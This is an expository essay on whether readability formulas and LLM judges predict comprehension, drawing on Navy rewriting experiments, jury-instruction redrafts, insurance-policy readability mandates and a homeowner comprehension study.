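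The 2026 study tested 20 scoring methods: six traditional formulas, four newer statistical models, two scores based on language models' estimates of a text's probability, two commercial systems that American schools and test-makers use, and six large language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer models and the large language models tended to do as poorly as the traditional formulas, and the commercial systems did especially badly. The methods showed no pattern of improvement from the 1940s to 2025.

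Of the simple word measures that outperformed them, surprisal was the best predictor overall. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a language model assigns to the word based on the preceding words, so a word with a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of 1 and one with a one-in-32 chance has a surprisal of 5. The original news paragraphs averaged 5.01 per word and the simplified ones 4.77. Nearly all the scoring methods were not significant predictors of backward eye movements. The two exceptions were scores based on a text's probability, which are closely related to surprisal.

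These results concern reading effort, not understanding. Gruteke Klein and colleagues argue that effort is the better criterion, because comprehension scores depend on how difficult the questions are, as well as the text. They also point to several studies in which adult native speakers read one version much more easily than another but understood both about equally well. So a formula could fail the eye-tracking test and still predict comprehension. But the test resembles a regulator's comparison of two drafts of the same document, and the results don't support the idea that a difference of a few points in the score reflects a difference in reading effort.

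### Do LLM judges do better?

A large language model asked to grade a text, in this case for difficulty, is called an LLM judge. *Readability Reconsidered* compared an LLM judge, the open model Llama 3.3 70B, with 15 traditional measures and three smaller specialised models on five collections of English texts. People had already given each text a difficulty level. The table shows how closely three of the measures matched those levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in rank and 0 is none. It ignores the sign of the correlation because some collections number their levels from hard to easy.

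| Collection | Texts | Flesch Reading Ease | Number of difficult words | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 180 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Literary and factual excerpts for schools | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Explanations written by GPT-4 | 897 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Explanations curated by people | 117 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| School science lessons | 2,295 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

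The statistic is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Averaged over the five collections, Reading Ease orders about 70% of pairs correctly and the LLM judge about 79%. A count of difficult words matches or beats Reading Ease on three of the five collections, so combining word and sentence length in an equation doesn't always improve on a single count.

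The LLM judge's advantage makes sense given the reasons people give for their ratings. In the study's analysis of comments on 90 of the GPT-4 explanations, raters mentioned vocabulary most often, but also whether a topic belonged to a particular stage of schooling and whether the text used examples or analogies. A syllable count doesn't measure whether a text uses an analogy that a small child would understand.

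Other comparisons are less favourable to LLM judges. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, tested ten open models on 14 datasets in six languages. When they simply asked a model for a rating, it beat the best traditional formula on only six of the 14. The average scores were 0.595 for the models and 0.599 for the formulas. These scores are correlations on 11 datasets and the share of pairs put in the right order on the other three. The comparison favours the formulas a little, since Grossman and Chen chose the best formula for each dataset after seeing the results. The gap varied widely between datasets. On sentences from medical texts, the model scored 0.736 and the formula 0.469, while on Russian sentences the formula led by 0.639 to 0.393.

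Better prompting made much more difference than the choice between model and formula. Grossman and Chen gave the model the definitions that the human raters had used, where these existed. They also averaged the model's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking only the most likely one. For instance, a 60% chance of level 4 and a 40% chance of level 5 gives a rating of 4.4. These changes raised the average to about 0.71. Combining the model's rating with a formula's score, weighted according to the model's stated confidence, raised it to 0.74 and beat the best formula on all 14 datasets. Word and sentence length evidently provide some information that the models' ratings don't.

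Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, found a similar split with newer models, which they allowed to reason before answering. On a collection of British educational texts and one of Slovenian schoolbooks, their best set-up ranked texts more accurately than any formula they tried. On two English collections that editors had made by rewriting each article at several levels, it ranked texts less accurately than average sentence length alone did. In one of these, Newsela, sentence length correlated with the level at 0.95. Thieffry and Martinc warn against reading much into this, because shortening sentences was one of the main ways the editors made the easier versions.

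All three comparisons of LLM judges measure agreement with levels that people assigned to texts, not what readers understood. In the school science lessons, for example, the "human judgement" is the grade whose curriculum the lesson came from. An LLM judge that agrees well with such labels reproduces the judgements of teachers and editors, who are probably good judges of difficulty but can be wrong about their readers. The eye-tracking study used readers' behaviour as the standard, and there the LLM judges did no better than the formulas. How accurate the ratings remain when somebody optimises a text for a better rating is a separate question.

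### Why a good ranking does not settle a pass

A law with a minimum readability score sorts texts into those that pass and those that fail, without ranking them. The accuracy of the sorting depends on how close the texts' scores are to the minimum.

If the Navy had accepted only passages at or below grade 9, roughly the reading level of its average recruit, the formula would have misclassified six of the 18. Four passages that ninth-grade readers could understand, including the one on saluting, would have failed. Two that were too hard for them, on uniforms and on washing clothes in sea water, would have passed. The count is unstable with so few passages, and a limit of grade 10 would have misclassified only two. More generally, if scores and comprehension follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.70, and the limit falls at the average, about a quarter of all texts end up on the wrong side.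 Most of these errors occur near the limit.

| How far the text's score lies above the limit | Chance that readers find it harder than the limit allows |
|---|---|
| Exactly at the limit | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation | 31% |
| One standard deviation | 16% |
| Two standard deviations | 2.5% |

(The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.)

State minimums for insurance policies are mostly between 40 and 50 on Reading Ease. At the same sentence length, ten points of Reading Ease correspond to 1.4 school grades, which is less than the formula's average error of 2.1 grades on the Navy's own passages. Policies that score 44 and 46 differ by about 0.3 of a grade. A New York regulator who rejects the first and accepts the second is applying the law correctly, but has almost no evidence that policyholders would understand the second better.

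LLM judges don't remove this difficulty, and they can also give different results for the same text. On news articles that teachers had adapted to three levels for learners of English, Thieffry and Martinc's best set-up ranked the texts moderately well, with a correlation of 0.51. Its score for picking the exact level was 0.36, when random guessing among three equally common levels would score about 0.33. The model was small, with nine billion parameters, and a larger one may well do better. When Thieffry and Martinc ran the same set-up twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and memory settings, it gave a different answer for 23% of them. An insurer could reasonably complain if the same policy passed one run and failed the next. A formula gives the same result every time, provided everyone counts in the same way.

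A minimum score is easier to defend for catching extreme cases. Flesch reported a score of 10 for a standard car insurance policy, 30 points below the most common minimum. At the same sentence length, that gap equals about 4.2 grades, or twice the average error. A policy that scores 10 is therefore very probably harder to understand than one that scores 40, as long as nobody wrote either of them to reach a score.

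## Does rewriting a text to raise its score make it clearer?

An insurer whose policy scores 10 has to rewrite it to meet New York's minimum, which legislators presumably set to help policyholders understand their policies. The US Navy had a similar hope for its technical manuals. In the mid-1970s it had about 25 million pages of them and added or revised some 400,000 pages a year. The Navy could not test them all on sailors, so the armed services increasingly required manuals to meet a readability score instead. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested whether an easier score helps readers in five experiments on 1,169 Navy recruits.

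### Eight passages in four versions

Duffy and U'Ren took eight passages from the Nelson-Denny, a standard reading test, kept the originals, and wrote three new versions of each. Four passages were stories and four were factual. One had about 600 words and the rest had about 200 each.

In one version, they replaced every word that was not on lists of common words, unless no substitute fitted. This changed 26% of the content words, and the replacements averaged 1.84 syllables, compared with 3.18 for the words they replaced. In another, they kept the vocabulary but rewrote the text in simple sentences of at most two phrases, adding or removing pronouns and connecting words to keep it flowing. The last version combined both changes.

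| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Shorter sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

Duffy and U'Ren followed the usual advice to prefer familiar words and simple grammar, rather than writing to the formula, and the grade fell by six as a result. The experiments are therefore a favourable test of the legislators' hope, because the writer was trying to be clear.

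The readers were male recruits in San Diego, most aged 17 to 20, and about 90% had finished high school. Each first took another form of the Nelson-Denny, which let the researchers separate strong readers from weak ones.

### What the recruits understood

In the first experiment, 230 recruits looked at the questions before reading the passage, then answered them. Researchers call this reading to do, as opposed to reading to learn, and interviews had suggested that it made up 70% of the reading in Navy jobs. Simpler words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, but shorter sentences had no significant effect. The weaker half of the recruits, who typically read at about grade 8.7, gained only about one point from the simpler words. They did slightly worse on the version with both simpler words and shorter sentences than on the originals.

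The recruits may have had enough time to struggle through any version. The second experiment therefore gave 571 recruits the standard test with just over half the time, and half of them answered none of the last ten questions. By chance, the strong readers were unevenly spread across the versions, so Duffy and U'Ren analysed only the medium and weak readers. Simpler words raised the weak readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7%. The version with shorter sentences produced the lowest scores in both groups, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

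Multiple-choice questions might also have been the problem, since people can answer some of them without reading the passage. In the third experiment, 124 recruits took cloze tests on two of the passages, similar to the tests sailors took when the Navy fitted its formula. Scores on the original and on the version with both changes differed by 1.5 percentage points, and no version was significantly better than another. With 31 readers per version, this experiment could have missed a modest effect.

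The fourth experiment repeated the first with 244 recruits, except that they saw the questions only after reading the passage, so they had to remember it. Strong readers again gained almost nothing. Weak readers did 13 percentage points better with the simpler words, the only gain in the series that Duffy and U'Ren considered large enough to matter. Yet simplifying the words had lowered the grade level by only 1.4, while shortening the sentences had lowered it by 4.2 and produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. The version with both changes had by far the lowest grade level, but weak readers' results on it fell between their results on the other two simplified versions, so choosing the version with the lowest score would not have given them the one that helped most.

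Insurance policyholders read in both ways. Someone who opens a policy to find out whether it covers a burst pipe is reading to do, and the changes helped least with that kind of reading. Someone who reads the policy on the day of purchase and has to remember a year later that it excludes floods is reading to learn.

### Good predictions, almost no effect

In the fifth experiment, Duffy and U'Ren reanalyzed the data from the first and fourth experiments, comparing the eight passages with one another within each version. A negative correlation means that passages with a higher grade level tended to get fewer correct answers, as the formula predicts.

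| Version | Correlation, questions seen in advance | Correlation, answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| Simpler words | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Shorter sentences | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| Both | −0.77 | −0.84 |

So the formula predicted comprehension quite well in three of the four versions, even though a six-grade improvement had made almost no difference for the same recruits reading the same passages. Because there were only eight passages, the correlation of −0.84 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.33 to −0.97. In a similar analysis of another form of the test, Entin and Klare (1978) found a correlation of only 0.10, which rose to 0.41 when they corrected for questions that people could answer without the passage. However, their readers were university students with plenty of time.

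The correlations also suggest that the questions were sensitive enough to detect an improvement. Scores differed between the easier and harder passages, and in the larger groups they rose three to five points when the words were simpler. An improvement close to the size of the change in grade level should have been visible.

Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a score can predict comprehension, even though changing it does little to improve comprehension, because conscientious writers both use plain words and organise their material well. An editor who changes only the words and sentences leaves the rest of the text as it was.

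Other studies are a little more encouraging. For a master's thesis, *Effect of Writing Style as Measured by the Flesch Reading Ease Formula*, Grub (1978) gave 34 members of the Iowa National Guard cloze tests on original and rewritten passages.

| Subject of passage | Reading Ease, original | Reading Ease, rewritten | Cloze score, original | Cloze score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 36 | 64 | 45.4% | 56.2% |
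| Motivation | 43 | 73 | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| Endurance | 44 | 56 | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Leadership style | 52 | 67 | 43.6% | 52.3% |

Comprehension rose on all four passages, but none of the gains was statistically significant, although two came close. With so few readers, a real benefit of five or ten points could easily have gone undetected. The results don't support using the score to judge how much a rewrite has helped. The passage on motivation had the biggest improvement in Reading Ease and the smallest gain in comprehension. Three of the four originals would have failed New York's minimum of 45, and all four rewrites would have passed.

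Of the guardsmen who read the rewritten passage on drug abuse, 61% called it the easiest they had been given, while a third of those who read the original called it the hardest. Reading Ease matched their opinions of difficulty more closely than it matched their understanding.

### What a shorter sentence can lose

Shortening a sentence can remove information. Bruce and colleagues give an example from a school reading series that editors had adapted to fit the formulas. In the original, a tree that gets the chance before another fire "will heal its own wounds by growing new bark over the burned part". The adapted version ends the sentence after "wounds" and begins a new one: "It will grow new bark over the burned part." Without the word "by", a child has to work out that growing bark is how the tree heals.

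The split lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade level from 8.3 to 3.3 and raises Reading Ease from 77 to 92, but it also removes the word that marked the explanation.

Most adults would supply the missing link about the tree without noticing, but some links can't be inferred. Anderson and Davison offer the pair "I moved the switch. The lights went off." Moving the switch may have turned the lights off, or the lights may have failed first and the speaker moved the switch to get them back on. Adding "because" before either sentence would show which happened. An insurance clause might read, "We do not cover frozen pipes unless you turn off the water before you leave." If it is split into "We do not cover frozen pipes. Turn off the water before you leave", the policyholder can no longer tell that turning off the water keeps the cover in force.

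Experiments with schoolchildren support the point about connecting words. Irwin and Pulver (1984), reviewed by Anderson and Davison, found that fifth- and eighth-graders understood cause and effect better when the text stated the link, even though the sentence was longer. The extra length troubled poor readers no more than good ones. But Anderson and Davison also mention a then-unpublished study in which seventh-graders understood texts with long sentences as well as texts with short ones, except for the bottom third of readers. So length itself may be a burden for some readers, the ones plain-language laws are meant to help.

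Sentences of the same length can differ in difficulty because of their structure. "What I did interested my grandchildren" and "My grandchildren watched what I did" have six words each. In research by Susan Kemper, elderly adults had more trouble paraphrasing sentences like the first, because the reader has to hold a whole clause in mind before reaching the main verb. They had less trouble with such sentences when they carried the most important point of the passage.

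Comprehension can also improve while the score gets worse. Beck and others (1984) revised two stories from school readers by replacing unclear pronouns, explaining ideas the children might not know, and spelling out how events were connected. The revised stories scored one grade harder on the Fry scale, another readability formula, but both skilled and less skilled third-graders remembered their central parts better.

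### Why easier words may not help

The other way to raise a score is to use shorter words, which did help the Navy's weak readers remember what they had read. It fails when the short word is less familiar than the long one. Changing the lease heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money" cut it from seven syllables to four but baffled tenants, who were familiar only with the original term. UXmatters reports that most of the drafters' other changes to the lease worked well, and they found this problem by testing.

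Anderson and Davison think that hard words predict poor comprehension mainly because of differences in readers' background knowledge. In one experiment they cite, people from India and the United States read letters about an Indian wedding and an American one, and each group remembered more about the wedding from its own culture. Only two words in the Indian letter, "sari" and "dhoti", would have been unfamiliar to any of the Americans, and neither was important to the story. Yet a test on those two words would have predicted very well who understood the letter, because it would have separated people who knew about Indian weddings from those who didn't. Replacing "dhoti" with "garment" would improve the letter's score on a formula that uses a list of familiar words, but it would teach the Americans nothing about Indian weddings.

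Background knowledge can outweigh a large difference in readability score. In a 1986 study that Anderson and Davison cite, sailors who did well on a test of Navy knowledge could understand Navy texts five grades harder than sailors who did badly could. Vocabulary alone often has a small effect. Freebody and Anderson (1983) replaced up to a third of the content words in school texts with harder synonyms, such as "pulverize" for "grind". Across this and three similar experiments, word difficulty accounted for about 4% of the variation in comprehension.

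In an insurance policy, "deductible", "replacement cost" and "actual cash value" look hard, and a drafter may be able to replace them with shorter words. But a policyholder who doesn't know that insurers distinguish between the price of a new roof and the value of an old one still needs an explanation, which will probably make the policy longer and may not improve its score.

### When a formula may be used

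Bruce and colleagues drew up a list of conditions under which a readability formula is valid:

- People can read the text at their own pace.
- The text is "honestly written".
- The organisation of the text as a whole makes no difference.
- The reader's purpose makes no difference.
- Averages say something useful about an individual text and an individual reader.
- The readers resemble the people on whom researchers validated the formula.

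An insurance policy meets the first condition and arguably none of the others. Most of these failures only make the score less accurate, which a regulator might accept. The "honestly written" condition is different, because a law that sets a minimum score gives drafters a reason to violate that condition.

Bruce and colleagues conclude that there is no field in which the conditions hold and a formula also improves on an intuitive estimate. This goes further than their evidence. The naval cadets' ratings they cite conflicted with Reading Ease scores, but they cite no test of which better predicts what readers understand. Intuition has problems too. Duffy and U'Ren, who also criticize the formulas, note that judges disagree when ranking texts by how understandable they are, and that experienced writers contradict one another's rules for clear prose.

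### Klare's reply

George Klare, whose 1976 review came up in the discussion of prediction, agreed that nobody should write to the formula. He saw formulas as tools for prediction and warned that mechanically cutting words and sentences might not make a text clearer. But he thought a formula could help a writer who used it to check a draft and then revised with judgement, looking for short words that also worked well. On this view, "Promise Money" is a poor choice of words, but it isn't a reason to avoid shorter ones.

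Klare's explanation for the experiments that found no benefit was that readers can make up for a difficult text if they are highly motivated, already know the subject or have plenty of time. He expected rewriting to help when none of these applied, the writer had simplified both words and sentences, and the change was large enough to take the text from above the readers' level to below it.

Duffy and U'Ren designed their experiments to meet his conditions.

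| What Klare's account requires | What the Navy experiments provided |
|---|---|
| Readers without strong motivation | Recruits taking a reading test that gave them little reason to try hard |
| An unfamiliar subject | General passages from a published test |
| Little time | A second experiment so fast that half the recruits never reached the last ten questions |
| Simpler words and simpler sentences | A version with both |
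| A change that spans the readers' level | Weak readers facing originals about three grades above their level and simplified versions about two grades below it |

The weak, hurried readers in the second experiment should therefore have gained most from the version with both changes. Instead, they gained more from simpler words alone, about five points, and adding shorter sentences seems to have reduced that gain.

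The best reply on Klare's behalf is that the rewriting was poor. Leslie Olsen and Rod Johnson later analysed the four versions and, as UXmatters reports, found that the changed texts had lost their cohesion, the connection between one sentence and the next. The sample passage that Duffy and U'Ren print, about Spanish soldiers stealing through a city at night, supports this. The original nearly always keeps its focus on the soldiers, while the simplified version keeps changing the subject, as in "A dark heap of the dead also reminded them." It also mistakenly changes the army's "van", meaning the troops at the front, to its "look-out".

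If this is right, easier words and sentences may have helped readers, but the damage to the text may have cancelled out the benefit. The idea that simple prose helps could then still be true, but the score would remain an unreliable guide. The damaged passages averaged grade 5.5, and an editor could not have told from that figure that they had become disjointed. A drafter who has to bring 69 pages of homeowners' policy up to a score of 45 is also more likely to write like the simplified passages than like a gifted editor.

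In 1976, Klare examined 36 experiments on rewriting. Of these, 19 found that readers understood or remembered more, six had mixed results and 11 found no effect. He suspected that the successful researchers had worked hard to change the underlying causes of difficulty as well as the features that the formulas count. In *Readable Computer Documentation* (2000), he still considered his earlier advice relevant to both predicting and producing readable writing. Klare and his critics agree that raising the score does not in itself make a text clearer, but they disagree about whether a careful writer gains anything by looking at it.

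Duffy and U'Ren also think a better score can be a useful goal in extreme cases, when readers don't know a large share of the words, the sentences are very complex and the task is more than looking something up. This holds only if the writer does not write to the formula. An old car insurance policy with a score of 10 may well be such a case.

### Redrafting that worked

The clearest successes come from American courtrooms. At the end of a trial, the judge tells the jurors what the law is and what they have to decide, usually by reading aloud from standard texts called pattern instructions. Many jurors don't understand them. *How Just Is Justice?* (Randall, 2019) describes research in which more than half of a group of former jurors thought that "a preponderance of the evidence", the ordinary standard of proof in a civil case, meant either a slow pondering of the evidence or looking at the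 exhibits in the jury room.

Robert Charrow, a lawyer, and Veda Charrow, a linguist, published the best-known redrafting study in 1979. They played 14 of California's standard civil jury instructions, twice each, to 35 people called for jury service in Maryland and asked them to explain each one in their own words. The language of the instructions accounted for the trouble people had, rather than the complexity of the legal ideas as rated by lawyers. The Charrows then rewrote the instructions and tested both sets on another 48 people, each of whom heard seven originals and seven rewritten ones. Understanding of the gist rose from 45% to 59%, and the improvement was statistically significant for nine of the 14 instructions.

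They had worked from a list of constructions that made legal language hard to follow. They turned nouns such as "failure" back into verbs, removed multiple negatives, replaced technical terms, moved misplaced phrases and put the points in a better order. They kept passives and embedded clauses where the surrounding text supported them, according to Anderson and Davison.

One of the Charrows' revisions left the Reading Ease score unchanged. California's definition of contributory negligence, the rule about injured people who were partly at fault, required "that it contribute as a proximate cause of the injury". In the Charrows' version, a plaintiff who was contributorily negligent "actually helped cause his own injury, through his own negligence", so the sentence now describes a person doing something instead of a factor contributing. Both full sentences have 17 words and, by an ordinary dictionary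 count, 32 syllables, so both score 30.3.

Anderson and Davison also describe revisions that aimed only to improve readability scores. People recalled these no better than the originals, and sometimes worse. Other accounts of the study mention only the successful set of revisions, so this comparison deserves some caution.

Robert Benson, a law professor, argued that the Charrows had dismissed sentence length too quickly. The sentences in their rewritten instructions were about 35% shorter than those in the originals, which may be part of why people understood them better. He has a point, because the Charrows changed many things at once and nobody can say how much each contributed. Benson also thought that 59% was not a good result, since no one would want to be tried by jurors who understood that little. When he gave three of the rewritten instructions on paper to law students and non-lawyers,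 both groups understood them almost fully. Jury instructions that a judge reads aloud also fail the first condition on Bruce and colleagues' list, because listeners can't slow down or go back.

Later studies replicated the main result. Steele and Thornburg, in *Jury Instructions*, tested pattern instructions from civil and criminal cases in the 1980s and found that jurors understood less than half of the content. Comprehension doubled after lawyers with no training in linguistics rewrote the instructions using published research and common sense, so the skill seems fairly easy to acquire.

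Randall's project at Northeastern University tested the jury instructions used in Massachusetts. *Tackling Legalese* (2014) reports experiments in which people heard six instructions and answered true-or-false questions about them. They did significantly worse on instructions with passive verbs and with presupposed information, meaning facts the wording takes for granted without stating. When the team removed both, comprehension improved significantly. Two further experiments in Randall's 2019 paper reduced passives and unfamiliar legal expressions, with similar results. The gains were larger for people recruited online than for undergraduates, which is encouraging because the online group was more like a real jury. People also understood more when they could read the instructions while listening, which doesn't change the text and so can't change its readability score.

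A good redraft sometimes raises the score, even when it makes the sentences longer. One of California's old instructions said, "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." The replacement is "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." Reading Ease rises from 7 to 65, although the average sentence grows from five words to 11. Randall points out that four of the ten original words are negative in form or meaning and that three are nouns made from verbs, which leave the listener to work out who fails to recollect what. The new sentence makes this explicit in everyday words, which are usually shorter.

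Courts have had little incentive to act on these findings. Steele and Thornburg explain that lawyers hesitate to rewrite an approved instruction because an appeals court may find a legal error in the new wording, while hardly any court will overturn a verdict because the jurors misunderstood the old one. In a 1977 Missouri case, a note from the jurors to the judge showed that they did not know whether a party had to prove all the elements of a claim or only some. The judge pointed out that the word "and" connected the elements. Everyone agreed that this was accurate, but the appeals court ruled that the judge should not have said it, because an approved instruction needs no clarification.

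## Have the mandates made documents clearer, or only higher-scoring?

American courts could keep their old jury instructions, but insurers in a growing number of states had to replace their old policies. The Michigan Bar Journal (1985) counted seventeen states that required simpler consumer policies by March of that year. A policy that meets such a requirement may well be clearer than the one it replaced, but it may also be much the same policy with different punctuation. The counting rules let a drafter raise a score substantially without changing anything that matters to a policyholder.

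### How far punctuation can carry a clause

Suppose an insurance exclusion is a single sentence of 60 words and 96 syllables, punctuated only with commas. Its Reading Ease score is 10.6, about what Flesch found for a standard car insurance policy. The counting rules that the New York State Senate publishes treat a semicolon as the end of a sentence, so changing four of the commas to semicolons gives the clause five sentences, averaging 12 words, and raises its score to 59.3.

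If six of the 60 words are also defined terms of four syllables each, the insurer may leave them out of the count. That leaves 54 words and 72 syllables and raises the score to 83.1, which is much closer to comics than to *Time* magazine on Flesch's scale.

| What the drafter does | Words counted | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 1 | 96 | 10.6 |
| Puts in one semicolon | 60 | 2 | 96 | 41.0 |
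| Puts in two | 60 | 3 | 96 | 51.2 |
| Puts in four | 60 | 5 | 96 | 59.3 |
| Leaves out the six defined words | 54 | 1 | 72 | 39.2 |
| Puts in four semicolons and leaves out the defined words | 54 | 5 | 72 | 83.1 |

Adding one semicolon to the 60-word passage is enough to reach the score of 40 that some states require, and adding two is enough for New York, but the policyholder has to read the same 60 words in every version.

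The exemption for defined words also gives insurers a reason to define more words. Defining a long word such as "deterioration", which may appear dozens of times in a policy, removes every use of it from the count. The definition itself is counted, but it appears only once. The reader, however, has another word to look up.

Some of the added semicolons may help readers slightly, because semicolons often separate the items of a list, and a list is usually easier to follow than an unbroken run of commas. But that improvement hardly seems worth 49 points. New York's regulator can presumably still reject a muddled policy, but a regulator who looks only at the certified score cannot tell whether the insurer rewrote the clause or just changed its punctuation.

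### What insurers did

It is harder to establish whether insurers tailor their policies to the formula in this way. The Michigan Bar Journal (1986) asked companies that sold life, health, car and home insurance in the state eight questions about plain English, and they were unusually frank about why they had rewritten their policies.

State Farm, which had the largest share of Michigan's home insurance market, introduced its first plain English homeowners' policy in February 1979 because several state legislatures had passed readability requirements. The contract was national, so the company introduced the new version even in states without a requirement. The Automobile Club of Michigan made all its new policies conform to a pending Michigan bill that would have required a Flesch score of at least 45. It also thought plain English would give it an edge over competitors.

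So at least one insurer drafted with a particular score in mind. That isn't evidence of cosmetic compliance, which means meeting a legal test without achieving the test's purpose. The club also used larger type and wider spacing than the bill required and printed its definitions in bold, none of which can affect a Flesch score. It moved Michigan's no-fault cover into the body of the policy because customers had to sort through several documents to find out what they had bought. The club seems to have wanted customers to understand the policy.

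Metropolitan, the life insurer, rewrote all its forms in 1960 to remove technical and legalistic expressions, long before any state scored a policy. It revised them again in 1979, this time using shorter sentences and calling the parties "you" and "we."

The companies were asked whether they had any market data or surveys showing that the rewriting had been worthwhile, and none did. The Automobile Club had received many letters from satisfied customers, and its sales staff and claims adjusters found it easier to explain what a policy covered. It had run some surveys before its new car policy came out, but described them as not extensive or particularly scientific. Apparently, nobody had given customers the old and new policies and asked them what each covered.

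The answers therefore show that insurers aimed at the minimum score, but not that they reached it with semicolons. An insurer that had done so would probably not have told a bar journal. The temptation to write for the score has probably grown since then, because a drafter can now check it after every edit. Some Texas banking contracts must meet a Flesch-Kincaid score as calculated by Microsoft Word, according to an article by British researchers in The Conversation, so a lender can run the official test itself. Health insurers also set their own targets. A trade association told the NAIC in 2010 that 87% of health plans had a target reading level for their letters and leaflets, InsuranceNewsNet reported.

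Researchers could look for evidence of writing to the formula in insurers' filings. Wisconsin's rules, for instance, require insurers to state the score and name the method or program that produced it. If insurers simply wrote as clearly as they could, the scores should thin out gradually on either side of a typical value, but if they edited until the policy passed, an unusual number should fall just above the minimum. A shortage of scores just below the minimum would prove little, because a regulator can reject those policies. Even a cluster just above it would show only that insurers were aiming at the score. Researchers would have to compare successive versions of a policy to see whether insurers had changed the wording or only the punctuation.

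Without a study like that, the best evidence on whether policies are clear comes from testing readers.

### What homeowners understood

In *Read But Not Understood*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) tested homeowners on the wording of the HO3, the most common home insurance template in the United States. They used the 2010 edition, which an insurance industry body wrote for national use and which descends from the simplified homeowners' contracts of the 1970s. That edition presumably meets the minimum readability score in the states that set one for home insurance.

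Most earlier experiments gave people a whole contract and then questioned them about it, so when people did badly, nobody could tell whether they had failed to understand the relevant clause or had never read it. Schwarcz and colleagues showed people only the clause that decided the question, on the same screen as the question. A real policyholder has to find that clause first. The four excerpts in the study totaled 756 words, 1.6% of the length of the 47,007-word Ohio policy that Bach and colleagues describe.

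The participants were 2,440 adults who had helped to choose or renew a policy on their own home. Nearly half had at least a bachelor's degree. A random 974 answered from general knowledge, judging whether a typical homeowners' policy would cover each loss. The other 1,466 saw the policy language. An answer counted as correct if it rightly said that the loss was definitely or probably covered, or definitely or probably not covered. People counted as confident if they were very or extremely sure of their answers.

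| Scenario | Does the policy cover it? | Correct without the clause | Correct with it | Confident without | Confident with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake damages the house | No | 39% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| An earthquake starts a fire that damages the house | Yes | 62% | 37% | 46% | 55% |
| A customer of a home business slips on the path | No | 48% | 64% | 36% | 46% |
| A guest at a small party slips on the path | Yes | 52% | 66% | 39% | 46% |
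| Hidden termite damage brings down a deck | No | 39% | 20% | 32% | 57% |
| Termite damage that the owner had ignored brings down a deck | No | 59% | 60% | 38% | 60% |
| A faulty switch, which the owner had stopped using, starts a fire | Yes | 53% | 21% | 40% | 41% |

(The figures are estimates that allow for differences between the two groups in age, income, experience with insurance and so on.)

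Reading the clause improved accuracy in three scenarios, made no difference in one and reduced it in three, by an estimated 18 to 33 percentage points. Across all seven, people answered correctly an average of about 50% of the time without the policy and 48% with it. That is a poor result for a document meant to tell people what they have bought. But the average depends on which scenarios the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how well Americans understand their insurance.

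With the clause, more people felt confident in every scenario except the faulty switch. On average, the share rose from 40% to 52%. In most scenarios, confident people were more likely to be right than unconfident ones, whether or not they had read the clause. In the scenario with hidden termites, though, the clause halved the share of correct answers and raised the share of confident people from 32% to 57%.

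People with a degree who also said they had read and understood their own policies did no better with the clause than everyone else. But only 170 people fit that description, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

### Why the order of the clauses matters

The HO3 grants coverage, excludes some losses, and then makes exceptions to the exclusions. For example, it covers direct physical loss to the property but excludes any loss caused directly or indirectly by earth movement, including earthquakes. It then makes an exception for direct loss by fire that results from earth movement. So the policy pays if an earthquake starts a fire that burns the house down, but not if the earthquake only cracks the walls.

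Schwarcz and colleagues think that many people stop reading, or stop paying attention, once they seem to have an answer. Someone whose house burned down after an earthquake might see "earthquake" in a list of exclusions and conclude that the insurer won't pay, missing the exception for fire in the last line. If the earthquake had only cracked the walls, stopping there would have given the right answer.

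The faulty switch fits this account too. The HO3 doesn't cover losses that result from the owner's neglect, which it defines as failing to take reasonable steps to save the property during or after the loss. Ignoring a sparking switch before the loss sounds like neglect but doesn't fit that definition. The definition comes after the word, and people who already know what "neglect" means have little reason to read it. The policy language did help with the clauses about slipping on the path, which have no late reversal.

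The strongest evidence for this account comes from the two earthquake scenarios. Both groups read the same clause, yet it raised accuracy by about 30 points in one scenario and lowered it by about 24 in the other. As Schwarcz and colleagues point out, length and readability cannot explain the difference because they were identical.

A score based on counts of words and sentences can't detect the problem, because it ignores the order of the sentences. A plain version of the clause might read, "We do not cover damage that an earthquake causes. We do cover damage by a fire that an earthquake starts." This version scores 82.5, which would satisfy every insurance readability law in the country, but a reader could still stop after the first sentence and miss the fire coverage. Putting the sentence about fire first would probably help people whose house had burned down, but it wouldn't change the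 score.

Short, familiar words can also mislead readers. "Neglect" has two syllables, and it misled people partly because most of them know it. Because the policy defines the word, New York would let an insurer leave it out when calculating the readability score.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Schwarcz and colleagues call their explanation speculative, and their data can't show whether people stopped reading or read on without understanding. Think-aloud interviews or eye tracking might settle that. The group with the policy language also had more to read, so they may have been more tired. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at the first scenario each person saw. But that check can't cover the scenario with the largest fall, the faulty switch, because everyone saw it last.

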